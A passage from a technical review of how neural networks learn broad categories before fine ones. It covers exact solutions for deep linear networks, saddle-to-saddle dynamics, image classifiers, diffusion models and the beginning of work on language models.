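The earlier subtraction shows that the split between birds and fish is stronger than the split between animals and plants exactly when a bird is less similar to a fish than to a plant. Suppose that similarity is 0.6 between two birds, −0.4 between a bird and a fish, and 0 between a bird and a plant. With eight items, the differences are 0.8 for animals and plants, 2.4 for birds and fish, and 0.4 for the canary and the robin. The network would learn to separate birds from fish well before it learned the other two distinctions.

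Living things are unlikely to meet this condition. In Rumelhart's training facts, the canary has more in common with the salmon than with the oak. A table that met the condition would also make the network separate birds from fish before animals from plants, but most evidence from infants shows the opposite order.

So the condition does not explain why children say "bird" before "animal". Saxe and colleagues note that the basic-level advantage mostly concerns naming, at a later age than children's first distinctions, so it need not conflict with progressive differentiation. They also cite experiments with artificial categories in which people often learn the basic level first even when every name is equally frequent. Their condition may apply there, since experimenters can choose the features of invented objects. Rogers and McClelland's account fits children's first words better because it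 allows the broad split to come first.

### What the solution assumes

The derivation assumes gradual learning, small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs and linear units. The learning rate has to be far below 1/*s* for the strongest mode (about 0.38 in the example), so learning requires smaller steps when the facts have stronger structure.

Small starting weights keep the modes separate and make *c* and *d* roughly equal. The solution does not apply to a network that already has substantial knowledge when training begins. The size of the starting weights also affects the trained network's internal activations. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same facts. Two networks that started from small weights ended with different activations on individual units, but the similarities between items were nearly identical in both. Two networks that started from large weights gave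 the same answers but had different similarities between items. Rogers and McClelland's choice to compare whole patterns instead of single units is therefore well founded if the starting weights are small.

When inputs are uncorrelated, no item resembles any other before learning starts. This fits a network with one input unit per item, such as Rumelhart's, but a child can see that two birds look alike. Saxe and colleagues suggest that the input might represent a later stage of processing, where the brain has already made similar things distinct. They also solved a special case with correlated inputs, where the correlations can speed up or slow down learning. Later theorists relaxed other assumptions.

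Linear units are the most restrictive assumption, because they cannot reproduce what the relation units do in Rumelhart's network. *Wings* should be on for "canary has" but off for "canary can", "salmon has" and "salmon can". In a linear network, the item and the relation each add a fixed amount to the activation of *wings*, so changing *can* to *has* must change it equally for both animals, but the correct answers require a rise of 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon. Saxe and colleagues list such context-dependent answers among the things their model does not capture, along with causal reasoning and the loss of knowledge in dementia. They write that the phenomena it does capture "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition".

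They support the extension to nonlinear networks by comparing a plot of the items' paths in Rogers and McClelland's simulation with a plot of the paths the formula predicts for data from an evolutionary tree. Both sets of paths branch in the same order. But the two networks learned from different data, so the comparison cannot test whether the formula predicts when a nonlinear network makes each split.

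## Since 2019: when learning in stages holds and when it fails

Almost no practical network, and no child, meets the assumptions of the exact solution. Theorists have since relaxed these assumptions one at a time and found that networks still learn broad categories before fine ones in some cases but not in others. Picturing training as a path from one saddle point to the next makes the results easier to follow.

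### Saddles, plateaus and drops

A network's loss is its total error as a function of its weights. Gradient descent, the general method that back-propagation is used for, changes the weights in a direction that reduces the loss, so it stalls where the loss is flat. A flat point can be a minimum or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The smallest example is a single mode with item weight *c* and forward weight *d*, whose loss is ½(s − cd)². For the mode that separates animals from plants, *s* is 1.73, so the loss is 1.50 when both weights are zero. It falls to 1.48 if both weights are 0.1, and rises to 1.52 if one is 0.1 and the other −0.1. At exactly zero neither weight changes, because the error signal to each is multiplied by the other. A network that starts close to zero therefore stays near it for a while before moving away.

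With several modes there is a chain of saddles. In the four-item example, the loss (half the sum of the squared errors over the whole table) starts at 6. It falls to 2.5 once the network has learned what all the items share, to 1 once it has separated animals from plants, and to 0 once it has separated the individual items. At 2.5 and 1, every mode is either complete or still near zero, so the weights barely move. If the starting weights are small enough, the plot of loss against time has plateaus separated by steep drops.

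Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that small starting weights put a very wide network close to a saddle and far from any minimum, while large ones do the reverse. They conjectured, but did not prove, that training from small weights moves from saddle to saddle. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this for a simpler network in which each input feature has its own pair of weights, and calculated which saddles the network visits and when it jumps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the proof to more layers. The features in these diagonal networks share no hidden units, so stages can arise just from multiplying one weight by another.

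A network can learn during a plateau in its loss. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) proves that a deep linear network can already classify its examples as well as the fully trained one does while its loss has hardly changed. At that point all its outputs are still close to zero, but the largest is the correct one. Dating a network's distinctions by its loss curve may therefore place them too late.

### Larger starting weights

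Theorists distinguish two regimes of training. In the rich regime, a network's internal representations change a great deal. In the lazy regime they hardly change, because the weights start out large and small adjustments are enough to fit the facts. Progressive differentiation is a change in representations, so it belongs to the rich regime.

The regime depends on how the layers compare in size as well as on how large the weights are overall. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer linear network exactly for a range of such imbalances. For a single mode, the imbalance is

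λ = d² − c²

and it keeps its starting value throughout training. Combining it with the earlier equations for *c* and *d* gives

da/dt = √(4a² + λ²) × (s − a)

where *a* is again the mode's current strength in the network's answers. If λ is 0, this is the equation that produces stages. If λ is large, the square root is close to the size of λ for every mode, so all the modes grow at the same pace, as they do without a hidden layer. The table shows when each mode of the four-item example reaches half strength, starting from 0.001.

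| Imbalance λ | What all items have in common | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 2.15 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The sign of λ affects the network's final representations. If the item weights are much larger than the forward weights, the items' hidden patterns all remain about equally different from one another, so they form no hierarchy. If the forward weights are much larger, the item weights are small enough to adapt to the facts, and the hidden patterns form a hierarchy whose levels all emerge together. A hierarchy in a trained network therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the broad categories first.

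Dominé and colleagues proved these results for balanced layers and uncorrelated inputs, and their simulations matched the formulas. In another simulation, they taught trained networks a new property of one item. Networks with λ at zero or above extended the property to related items, but networks with strongly negative λ did not extend it along the hierarchy.

Large starting weights don't always remove the stages. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) simulated linear networks whose starting weights were large but carried only a few modes. The loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus and drops. With ordinary random weights, the plateaus shortened gradually as the starting size increased, and at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex.

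A broad-to-narrow order can even occur in the fully lazy regime, for a different reason. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites earlier work on infinitely wide networks, where the learning speed of each pattern depends on how the untrained network responds to the inputs. As a result, common architectures learn simple patterns faster. Such a network could learn a broad distinction early if that distinction were also simple, but its representations would not branch.

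Nobody knows where a brain would fall on this scale. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* (Peck, Lu and Rissman, 2026) offers a hint. People learned sequences of images that followed conflicting rules in different contexts, without any cue to the context. Networks could do the same if their starting weights had the right variance.

### Weights that already hold knowledge

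In 2022 Lukas Braun and three colleagues extended the exact solution to two-layer linear networks that begin with structured weights, which can represent prior knowledge, provided the two layers are balanced (λ = 0). Their solution implies that such a network cannot, in theory, learn the reverse of what it already knows.

A single mode shows why. If λ is 0 and *c* and *d* have the same sign, they are equal and their product is c², which can never be negative. If the network has learned a strength of +1 and the facts change so that the correct strength is −1, both weights shrink together towards zero and stop at the saddle. In simulations, rounding errors push the network off the saddle, but only after a very long delay. If λ is not 0, one weight can pass through zero while the other keeps its sign, and Dominé and colleagues proved that reversal then succeeds.

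They found that training on a new task can overwrite an old one whatever the value of λ, so imbalance doesn't prevent forgetting. Rumelhart's network had the same problem when it was trained on the penguin.

### Inputs that resemble one another

The 2019 theory allowed inputs to resemble one another only in a special case. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that the 2019 solution still applies if the similarities among the inputs and the similarities among the correct answers have the same modes. This condition holds when things that look alike also share properties in the same pattern. A whale breaks the condition because it looks like a fish but has the insides of a mammal.

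When the condition holds, a mode has an association strength *s* and an input strength *d* (no longer the forward weight), which measures how much the inputs vary along that mode. In a network with one hidden layer, the mode grows at a rate set by *s* and ends at *s*/*d*. Without a hidden layer, it follows

b(t) = (s/d) × (1 − e^(−dt))

so its pace depends on *d* alone. The modes no longer grow together, as they did when every *d* was 1. Suppose the inputs resemble one another to the degree calculated earlier for the evolutionary tree, which gives *d* = 1.41 for animals against plants, 0.82 for birds against fish and 0.36 for the canary against the robin. A network with no hidden layer then reaches half strength on these distinctions at times 0.5, 0.8 and 1.9.

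Learning broad categories before narrow ones requires a hidden layer only if the inputs contain no hierarchy, which weakens the 2019 theory's conclusion that a hidden layer is necessary. The appearance of animals and furniture is already partly hierarchical, so the order in which an infant learns to tell them apart can't show whether she has a shared internal representation that changes as she learns.

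### Base rates first, in networks and people

Rubruck and colleagues focused mainly on the very start of training, before a learner tells any items apart. The best guess at that stage is the base rate of each property, meaning the share of all items that have it. They call this the optimal constant solution.

Linear networks first learn what all items have in common if they have trainable bias terms. A bias works like an extra input unit that is always on, so every training example strengthens its connections. In the four-item example, adding a bias to the hidden layer raises the strength of the mode that all items share from 2.65 to 5.92 and leaves the other modes unchanged. The shared mode then reaches half strength at time 0.6 instead of 1.5, well before animals separate from plants at 2.2. Rubruck and colleagues proved that this mode must be the strongest if the constant pattern is a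 mode of both the inputs and the answers and all the similarities are positive.

They also trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on a hierarchical task with handwritten digits as the items. These nonlinear networks drifted towards base rates even without bias terms. The similarity between digit images could have the same effect as a bias. To test this, they placed each kind of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that different digits had nothing in common, and the drift disappeared. This evidence comes from simulation, but the control makes the cause fairly clear.

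They then gave people the same task. Ten participants learned which three plants went with each of eight planets, in hour-long sessions on three days. The plants formed a hierarchy because some went with several planets and others with only one. Participants pressed three buttons on each trial and repeated the trial until they chose correctly. For each level of the hierarchy, the researchers measured the proportion of wrong plants that participants left unpressed.

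This score dropped at first for the plants that went with the most planets, because participants chose those plants even when they were wrong. Random early responses would have given the same score at every level. Linear networks with bias terms and convolutional networks showed the same drop, but linear networks without bias terms learned the task without it. A second group of 46 people, tested online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

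The replication makes the behaviour credible, but its cause is uncertain. Rubruck and colleagues say they can't tell whether it comes from something like a bias term in the brain or from the resemblance between the pictures of planets. A simpler possibility is that participants pressed the most common plants on purpose. They earned a bonus point for each button they got right on their first attempt, so this would have earned the most points for anyone who had not yet learned the planets. The participants' early bias also looked more like the bias in networks with no hidden layer, which was briefer than in networks with one.

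Stage-like learning in animals is similarly ambiguous. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, point out that an animal moving through a series of strategies may be testing hypotheses, but networks produce the same series with no notion of a strategy. In the networks, each apparent strategy reflects learning slowing near a saddle point.

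### Noise and the reason for stopping early

Real observations contain errors. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, worked out what a linear network learns from noisy data. They used a "teacher" network with a few true modes to generate the training answers, added random noise, and trained a "student" network on the result.

The noise produces modes of its own. If there are as many properties as items, and the noise has the standard size used in the theory, these modes have strengths between 0 and 2. A true mode of strength 1 or less is lost among them and can't be recovered from the training data. A stronger one stands out, but the noise exaggerates its strength and distorts its pattern. The table gives examples, with the overlap between the distorted and true patterns (1 is perfect) and the time the student's mode takes to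 reach half strength from a start of 0.001.

| Mode | Strength in the training data | Overlap with the true pattern | Half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| true mode of strength 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| true mode of strength 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| strongest noise | 2.00 | 0 | 1.9 |
| noise of strength 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.5 |

The student learns the true modes first and most of the noise later, so its error on new examples falls at first and then rises as it fits the noise. This explains why practitioners stop training when performance on new examples begins to worsen. Lampinen and Ganguli found that the lowest error a network can reach this way depends mainly on the structure of the task and hardly at all on the size of the network. They proved the formulas for very large tables and for students whose starting weights are already aligned to the training data, but in simulations the formulas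 also closely approximated students that started with random weights.

For hierarchical facts, the weakest true modes separate individual items. Noise obscures these modes first, so a learner with poor data may learn the category *bird* but never reliably learn *canary*, however long it trains.

### Nonlinear units and other architectures

Linear networks can't give the context-dependent answers that Rumelhart's relation units make possible. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) added gates that switch parts of a linear network on or off depending on the input, so one pathway could handle "has" questions and another "can" questions. They derived an exact description of how such networks learn, in which pathways race to fit the training data and those that serve many kinds of input tend to win. This supports Rogers and McClelland's emphasis on a layer that all relations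 share, although the designer of a gated network chooses the gates in advance.

Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary nonlinear networks, starting with a small network at its best solution. If one of its hidden units is replaced with two copies, each with half of the outgoing weight, the larger network gives the same answers and training doesn't change its weights. The best solution of a small network is therefore a flat point in every larger one, and usually a saddle. Two units with identical weights also receive identical corrections, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Training can follow this route to a small network's best solution, pause there, and then start using one more unit.

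They proved that these flat points and routes exist in networks with ordinary hidden layers, convolutional filters or attention heads (the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text). The evidence that training follows these routes comes from approximate arguments and simulations, mostly for two-layer networks. In networks of ReLU units, which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise, learning adds one bend at a time to the function the network computes.

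A linear network learns in stages because the patterns in its data differ in strength, but simplified attention networks can learn in stages because small initial differences between heads grow. Near zero, the size *v* of an attention head grows roughly as dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger reaches 1 at time 99, when the other is still at 0.04. If growth were proportional to *v*, as in a linear network, the smaller head would be at 0.8 when the larger reached 1. In simulations where all the patterns were equally strong, the linear network learned them together after one initial plateau, but the attention network still learned in steps. Stepwise drops in an attention network's loss are therefore not evidence that its data are hierarchical.

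Strong patterns still tend to come first in some nonlinear networks. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe learning as alternating between two phases: dormant units slowly turn towards a useful direction, then one grows rapidly and the loss drops. They proved that this description is exact for diagonal linear networks as the starting weights approach zero. They also used it to show that networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, learn waves around the clock, starting with the one that has the largest coefficient, much as a linear network learns the waves in a ring of items.

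Other proofs cover narrower cases. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that when a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle by the fastest route, a single pattern dominates the weights of its deeper layers. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures difficulty by the leap, which is roughly how many new inputs a network must combine at once before it makes any progress. Its main conjecture implies that, with 100 inputs, a task with a leap of 3 takes about 100 times as long as one with a leap of 2. The paper proves it for one class of functions in two-layer networks. By this measure, difficulty depends on both the strength of each pattern and whether early learning helps the network learn what follows.

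The theory fails for some common units. The S-shaped function tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network begins like a linear one and its weights first align with a single pattern. That alignment does not last away from zero, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that such networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Rumelhart's network uses a shifted and rescaled tanh, so the theory may help explain why it separates plants from animals first, but not why it then separates birds from fish and later robins from canaries.

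## Image networks: broad classes, simple patterns and short-range structure

Rumelhart's network learned hand-written facts about eight things. An image classifier learns from photographs, often more than a million, to assign each one the right label from as many as a thousand. The standard collection, ImageNet, takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, but the classifier isn't given the hierarchy. Each label has its own output unit, so as labels, *tabby cat* is as different from *Persian cat* as from *airliner*.

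In an image classifier, any hierarchy has to come from resemblances among the photographs, whereas in Rumelhart's network the inputs were all equally different and the answers contained the hierarchy. Inputs that resemble each other in this way can lead even a network without a hidden layer to learn broad classes first, so finding that order in image classifiers doesn't confirm the explanation Saxe and colleagues gave for Rumelhart's network.

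### Mistakes during training

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) studied the mistakes of image classifiers with confusion matrices, tables that count how often a network labels images of one class as another. They reordered the tables to put similar classes next to each other. In trained networks, more than 98% of the mistakes fell into two blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and one for artifacts. If the networks had chosen wrong labels at random, only about half would have.

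They then trained AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and drew the table after the first, second and last epochs. The two large blocks were visible after one epoch, and smaller groups appeared inside them after the second. By the end, the network mostly confused classes within narrow groups. Because the first table was drawn after a full epoch, or about 1.2 million images, the tables don't show what happened earlier in training.

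A network can also get a broad group right by luck, since a random guess picks the correct one of two equal groups half the time. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, controlled for this. They sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and also into three random groups of the same sizes. They trained networks on the original classes as usual and counted an answer as correct for a grouping if it fell in the right group. If the network names the exact class with probability *a*, its expected accuracy on the random groups is

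a + (1 − a) × (0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080²) ≈ a + 0.44(1 − a)

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, ended with *a* = 0.79, which gives 0.88. Its measured accuracy was 87.6% on the random groups and 97.7% on the real ones, so only about one in nine of its mistakes crossed a broad boundary. It reached 95% of its final accuracy on the real groups after 6 of its 200 epochs, but took 64 epochs on the random groups.

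Malashin and colleagues also divided the animals into finer and finer categories. The table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy.

| Number of animal groups | Random groups | Groups from WordNet | Random ÷ WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 96 | 12 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 105 | 13 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 109 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 114 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 114 | 48 | 2.4 |

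The network learned broader groups sooner. Part of the increase down the table comes from the measure, because lucky guesses help less when there are more groups. The random groups show how large that effect is. The network learned the real groups faster than the random ones at every level, but the difference shrank once there were more than four groups.

The effect also appeared in a smaller ResNet, in MobileNet and in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention. It was weaker on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images with only five narrow classes in each broad class.

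The two studies disagree about how well early layers separate the broad classes. Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer and concluded that early layers separate broad groups almost as well as the output does, and that these layers settle within the first two epochs. If so, the network would learn broad classes first because its early layers finish learning first. But when Malashin and colleagues ran a similar test on ResNet-18, accuracy on the three broad groups was 73% after the first block of layers, 80% after the second, 88% after the third and 96% after the fourth. Always answering "artifact" would score about 52%, so the early layers contain useful information, but far less than the late ones. This fits better with the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, in which every layer showed the same hierarchy, and layers nearer the output showed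 it more strongly.

Alsallakh and colleagues also tried teaching the hierarchy directly. They added branches to AlexNet that sorted images into groups, starting with three broad groups at the first layer, and removed the branches after training. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.0% of images, down from 19.6%. They credited the hierarchy, but the branches also sent error signals straight to the early layers, which can speed up training by itself. Separating the two causes would require training the same branches on random groups.

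### What happens to the hierarchy later

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, followed six networks through 400 epochs on a smaller version of ImageNet and compared classes by the weights leading to their output units. At first, the weights of the most similar classes became more alike. Their similarity peaked at about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in transformers, then declined as the networks learned to tell those classes apart. Agreement with WordNet also rose quickly early on, and faster in the convolutional networks.

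Malashin and colleagues measured the same agreement in ResNet-50's hidden layers. The correlation between distances in the top layers and distances in WordNet rose steeply in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 midway through training, and then fell. If training continues until a network makes no mistakes on its training images, the patterns for each class converge towards a single point and these points spread out evenly, which is called neural collapse. Complete collapse would erase the hierarchy. After 350 epochs of training towards this state, a ResNet's average class patterns were still arranged hierarchically, though less clearly than before. The hierarchy in an image classifier may therefore be partly temporary. In Rumelhart's network it lasts, because the network cannot answer correctly without representing what birds have in common.

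### Pixels in, properties out

An image version of Rumelhart's network would take photographs as input and predict properties instead of labels. Jain and colleagues reported that their version of Rogers and McClelland's model, trained on raw pixels, reproduced several of the original's predictions. Their one-page abstract gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how closely the order of learning matched the original's. Training on pixels also only partly answers the complaint about hand-made features, because people still choose the properties the network learns to predict.

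Training a network on labels or on properties affects what it learns. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Beyond Object recognition*, contrasted the theory that the brain's main pathway for recognising objects classifies them with the theory that it builds representations that support descriptions, actions and other uses. To compare them, the researchers trained two AlexNets on 330,000 images of 86 kinds of thing. One learned to name the category, and the other learned to produce all the features that people had listed for it. The two networks developed very different representations, and those of the feature-trained network better matched people's judgements of how similar the images were. This supports Rogers and McClelland's choice to train on properties, but the study concerns the result of learning rather than the order in which it happens.

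Training only on broad labels also differs from stopping early. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) started with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers used that network's representations to define four broad labels, then trained a similar network from scratch on those labels. When they plotted 50,000 images along each network's two main directions of variation, the four groups overlapped in the first network but occupied separate regions in the second. A network learning 1,000 classes may separate broad groups early, but its representations need not look like those of a network that learns only the broad groups.

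### Four meanings of "coarse"

Researchers often say that networks learn "coarse" things first, but they use the word for at least four different things:

- a broad class, such as *animal*, as opposed to *tabby cat*;
- the low spatial frequencies of an image, which are what remains after blurring;
- a simple rule for turning inputs into answers;
- low-order statistics, such as the average brightness of each pixel, as opposed to patterns that involve many pixels at once.

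The ImageNet experiments support the claim about broad classes, but Malashin and colleagues found no evidence that networks learn these classes first by relying on blurry outlines, or low spatial frequencies. Outlines could explain the order because an animal and a truck still look different when blurred, while two breeds of terrier may not. To test this, they blurred images to different degrees and showed them to ResNet-50 at epochs 10 and 195 and to a vision transformer at epochs 5 and 140. If the early networks relied on outlines, blurring should have harmed them less than the later ones, but there was no such difference for broad or narrow classes. The ResNet-50 test may have come too late, however. By epoch 10 the network had already passed 95% of its final accuracy on the three broad groups, so it could have relied on outlines briefly before then.

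The word "frequency" can also describe the rule a network learns. A low-frequency rule gives answers that change slowly as the input changes. In y = sin(x) + sin(10x), for example, sin(x) is the low-frequency part. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues, and separately another group, reported that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a rule first. A rule can change slowly with its input and still depend on fine details of the image, so a blurring test doesn't measure this kind of frequency. The idea is also hard to apply to a thousand classes, because they have no natural order along which answers could change slowly or quickly.

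*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), by Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues, tests the claim about simple rules. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method and adjusts weights after small batches of examples.) The researchers trained a deep convolutional network to classify pictures as belonging to the first five or the last five of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 collection. Each half mixes animals with vehicles, so the boundary follows no broad category. The researchers compared this network with smaller ones made from its 2, 4 and 6 shallowest layers. At each stage of training, they measured how much of the deep network's information about the correct answers each smaller network also had.

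They proposed that the deep network first learns little more than the smallest network could, then matches the next smallest, and so on, and their experiments supported this. The deep network also kept what it had learned early after it began to fit quirks of its training images. They acknowledged that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even so, the result separates two meanings of "coarse", simple patterns and broad classes, because the network learned simple patterns first in a task with no broad classes.

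The average of a pixel is a first-order statistic, the correlation between two pixels is second-order, and the average product of three pixels is third-order. Suppose that each pixel is either +1 or −1. One class contains triples of pixels whose product is +1, and another contains triples whose product is −1, with all such triples equally likely. In both classes every pixel averages 0 and every pair of pixels is uncorrelated, so the classes differ only in their third-order statistics. According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), networks learn lower-order statistics first. Recent work on image generators gives the clearest explanation of why.

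### Diffusion models and variance

A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, solved the training of a linear version. They showed that this model learns only from the average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels, so it would learn the same thing from photographs as from random patterns with the same averages and correlations.

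The correlations split into modes, much as the table of facts about living things did. Each mode is a pattern across the whole image, and its variance λ measures how much the images differ along it. In faces, the modes with the most variance describe overall shape and those with the least describe fine texture. If σ is the size of the noise, the ideal model multiplies each mode by

λ / (λ + σ²)

so it keeps modes that stand out from the noise and removes those buried in it. In a network with no hidden layer, the gap between the actual weight and this ideal shrinks in proportion to

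e^(−2η(λ + σ²)t)

where η is the learning rate. This is the earlier result for networks without a hidden layer, in which the pace of a mode depends on how much the inputs vary along it. With σ = 1, the model learns a mode of variance 100 about 50 times as fast as one of variance 1, since 101 / 2 ≈ 50. Modes of variance 0.1 and 0.01 take almost the same time, because noise dominates both. A hidden layer removes that floor. The growth rate then depends on λ alone, so the mode of variance 0.01 grows at a tenth of the pace of the other.

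Generating an image uses every noise level, including very low ones where λ matters most. Wang and Pehlevan found that the training time a mode needs to appear in generated images is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so a mode with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. They suggested this might explain why generated images often have malformed finger joints or letter strokes, since training may stop before the model has learned the fine modes. Their account concerns the order of learning during training, whereas other researchers have found a similar order as a model generates each image, which a fully trained model could also show.

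In this model, three meanings of "coarse" nearly coincide. The model learns only low-order statistics, and it learns those with the most variance first. In photographs, these tend to be low spatial frequencies. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) cites a result by Bardone and colleagues that a two-layer network also learns the statistics of its data in succession, so the order is not limited to linear models.

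The order depends on the architecture, though. In Wang and Pehlevan's experiments, a deep fully connected network learned high-variance modes first. A convolutional U-Net, which processes an image through small windows, learned many modes at almost the same time and learned small patches first. In their theory, sharing weights across the image only speeds up learning, so they attributed the difference to the small windows.

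### Parts before wholes

Another line of work also finds that small-scale structure comes first, for a different reason. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a physics thesis from Lausanne, uses data generated by an artificial grammar. A high-level symbol, such as a cat, expands into parts, each part expands into smaller parts, and the last expansion produces the visible pixels or words. Each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways. For example, a cat's face may have pointed or folded ears.

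The learner has to discover which combinations are interchangeable. It can do so because interchangeable combinations occur in the same surroundings, as when both kinds of face appear above the same kinds of body. Word2vec, a method for representing words, uses the same clue when it gives similar patterns to words that occur near the same neighbours. But the learner can only detect that two bodies occur with the same kind of face once it treats different faces as alike. It therefore has to learn the grammar from the bottom up, and wider contexts take more examples to learn.

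Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) proved in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* that the number of examples a diffusion model needs grows as a power of the context size, rather than exponentially, which would make long contexts impractical to learn. A model trained on an intermediate amount of data should therefore produce samples that are coherent over short distances but not as a whole. They also found this pattern in models trained on ImageNet photographs and on a large collection of web text, where coherence extended over longer spans as training time and the number of examples increased.

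This is compatible with Wang and Pehlevan's finding that a linear model learns the overall layout before the details, because the two results concern different properties. A high-variance mode might be a bright upper half and a dark lower half, which a model can reproduce without having learned anything about objects. Long-range coherence requires, for example, that an animal's head match its tail. A half-trained model could therefore get the overall distribution of light right and draw a convincing eye, but on an anatomically impossible body.

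More examples help partly because they contain more combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested this with four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. It trained models on some of the combinations, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total, and asked them to generate the rest. Covering more combinations improved the results more than adding images of the same ones did. For example, a model that has seen a thousand red circles may gain less from another thousand than from a few green ones.

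### When details come first

Categories that depend on a single detail can form all at once. *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) describes a network that learned to sort images by a few local features, including a dorsal fin and the lower end of a tail. Almost every unit in its last layer learned to detect one or both of these. The patterns for different categories moved apart as soon as the network began receiving labels, and changed little afterwards. In the researchers' earlier models, where the categories depended on the whole image, the separation was gradual. They warned that the network had overfitted a small dataset, which greatly exaggerated the effect. The task also had only one level of categories, so it couldn't show a narrow class forming before a broad one.

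A network's preference for simple rules can lead it to rely on spurious cues, such as recognising an object by its usual background. Alsallakh and colleagues converted ImageNet's test images to grey and found that the accuracy of GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet, fell by 84% for lifeboats and 58% for tennis balls. Both objects have distinctive shapes, but most of the training images for each shared a colour. They also found that GoogLeNet recognised ping-pong balls better from its intermediate layers than from its output, which suggests that some narrow classes need only simple features.

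Those tests used fully trained networks, so they show that the networks relied on such cues but not when they learned them. A clear counterexample to broad-first learning would be a network that recognises lifeboats by their colour before it can tell boats from animals. Malashin and colleagues reported averages over a thousand classes, which could hide such cases because a few easily recognised classes would barely change the average. Finding them would require comparing each class's learning curve with that of its broad group.

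## 2025–2026: the order in which language models acquire concepts

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its training includes no table of items and properties and no class labels, so any categories it forms have to come from which words appear in which contexts. Ordinary text contains the facts that Rumelhart's network learned, such as that canaries sing and salmon swim, but it mixes them with grammar, spelling, arithmetic and everything else people write about.

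A direct test of progressive differentiation would measure broad and narrow categories from one hierarchy at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The main studies of 2025 and 2026 do not do this. Some follow models through training but measure skills, or categories at only one level of breadth, while others measure hierarchies only in finished models.

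### The exact solution applied to text

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the theory of deep linear networks to next-word prediction. They represent a body of text as a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, the text before a word. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

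Their example uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Rumelhart's network received an item and predicted its attributes, whereas this model receives an attribute and predicts the item. The facts are the same, so the four-item table from the 2013 theory can serve here too. Three of its seven contexts look like this:

| Context | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
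| The organism that can grow is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The organism that can move is | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The organism that can fly is | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The singular value decomposition splits the full table into the same modes as before, except the one that all four items share, because subtracting the averages removes it. The split between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the two narrower splits have a strength of 1 each.

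In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's data, the strongest mode separates plants such as *apple* and *tulip* from animals such as *dog* and *shark*. The second separates mammals from other animals such as *trout* and *eagle*. Combining modes picks out nested groups. One mode gives animals, two give mammals and three give felines. Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive the order of learning from a simplified model trained on squared error. This model obeys the same equations as a linear network with one hidden layer, so it learns strong modes faster.

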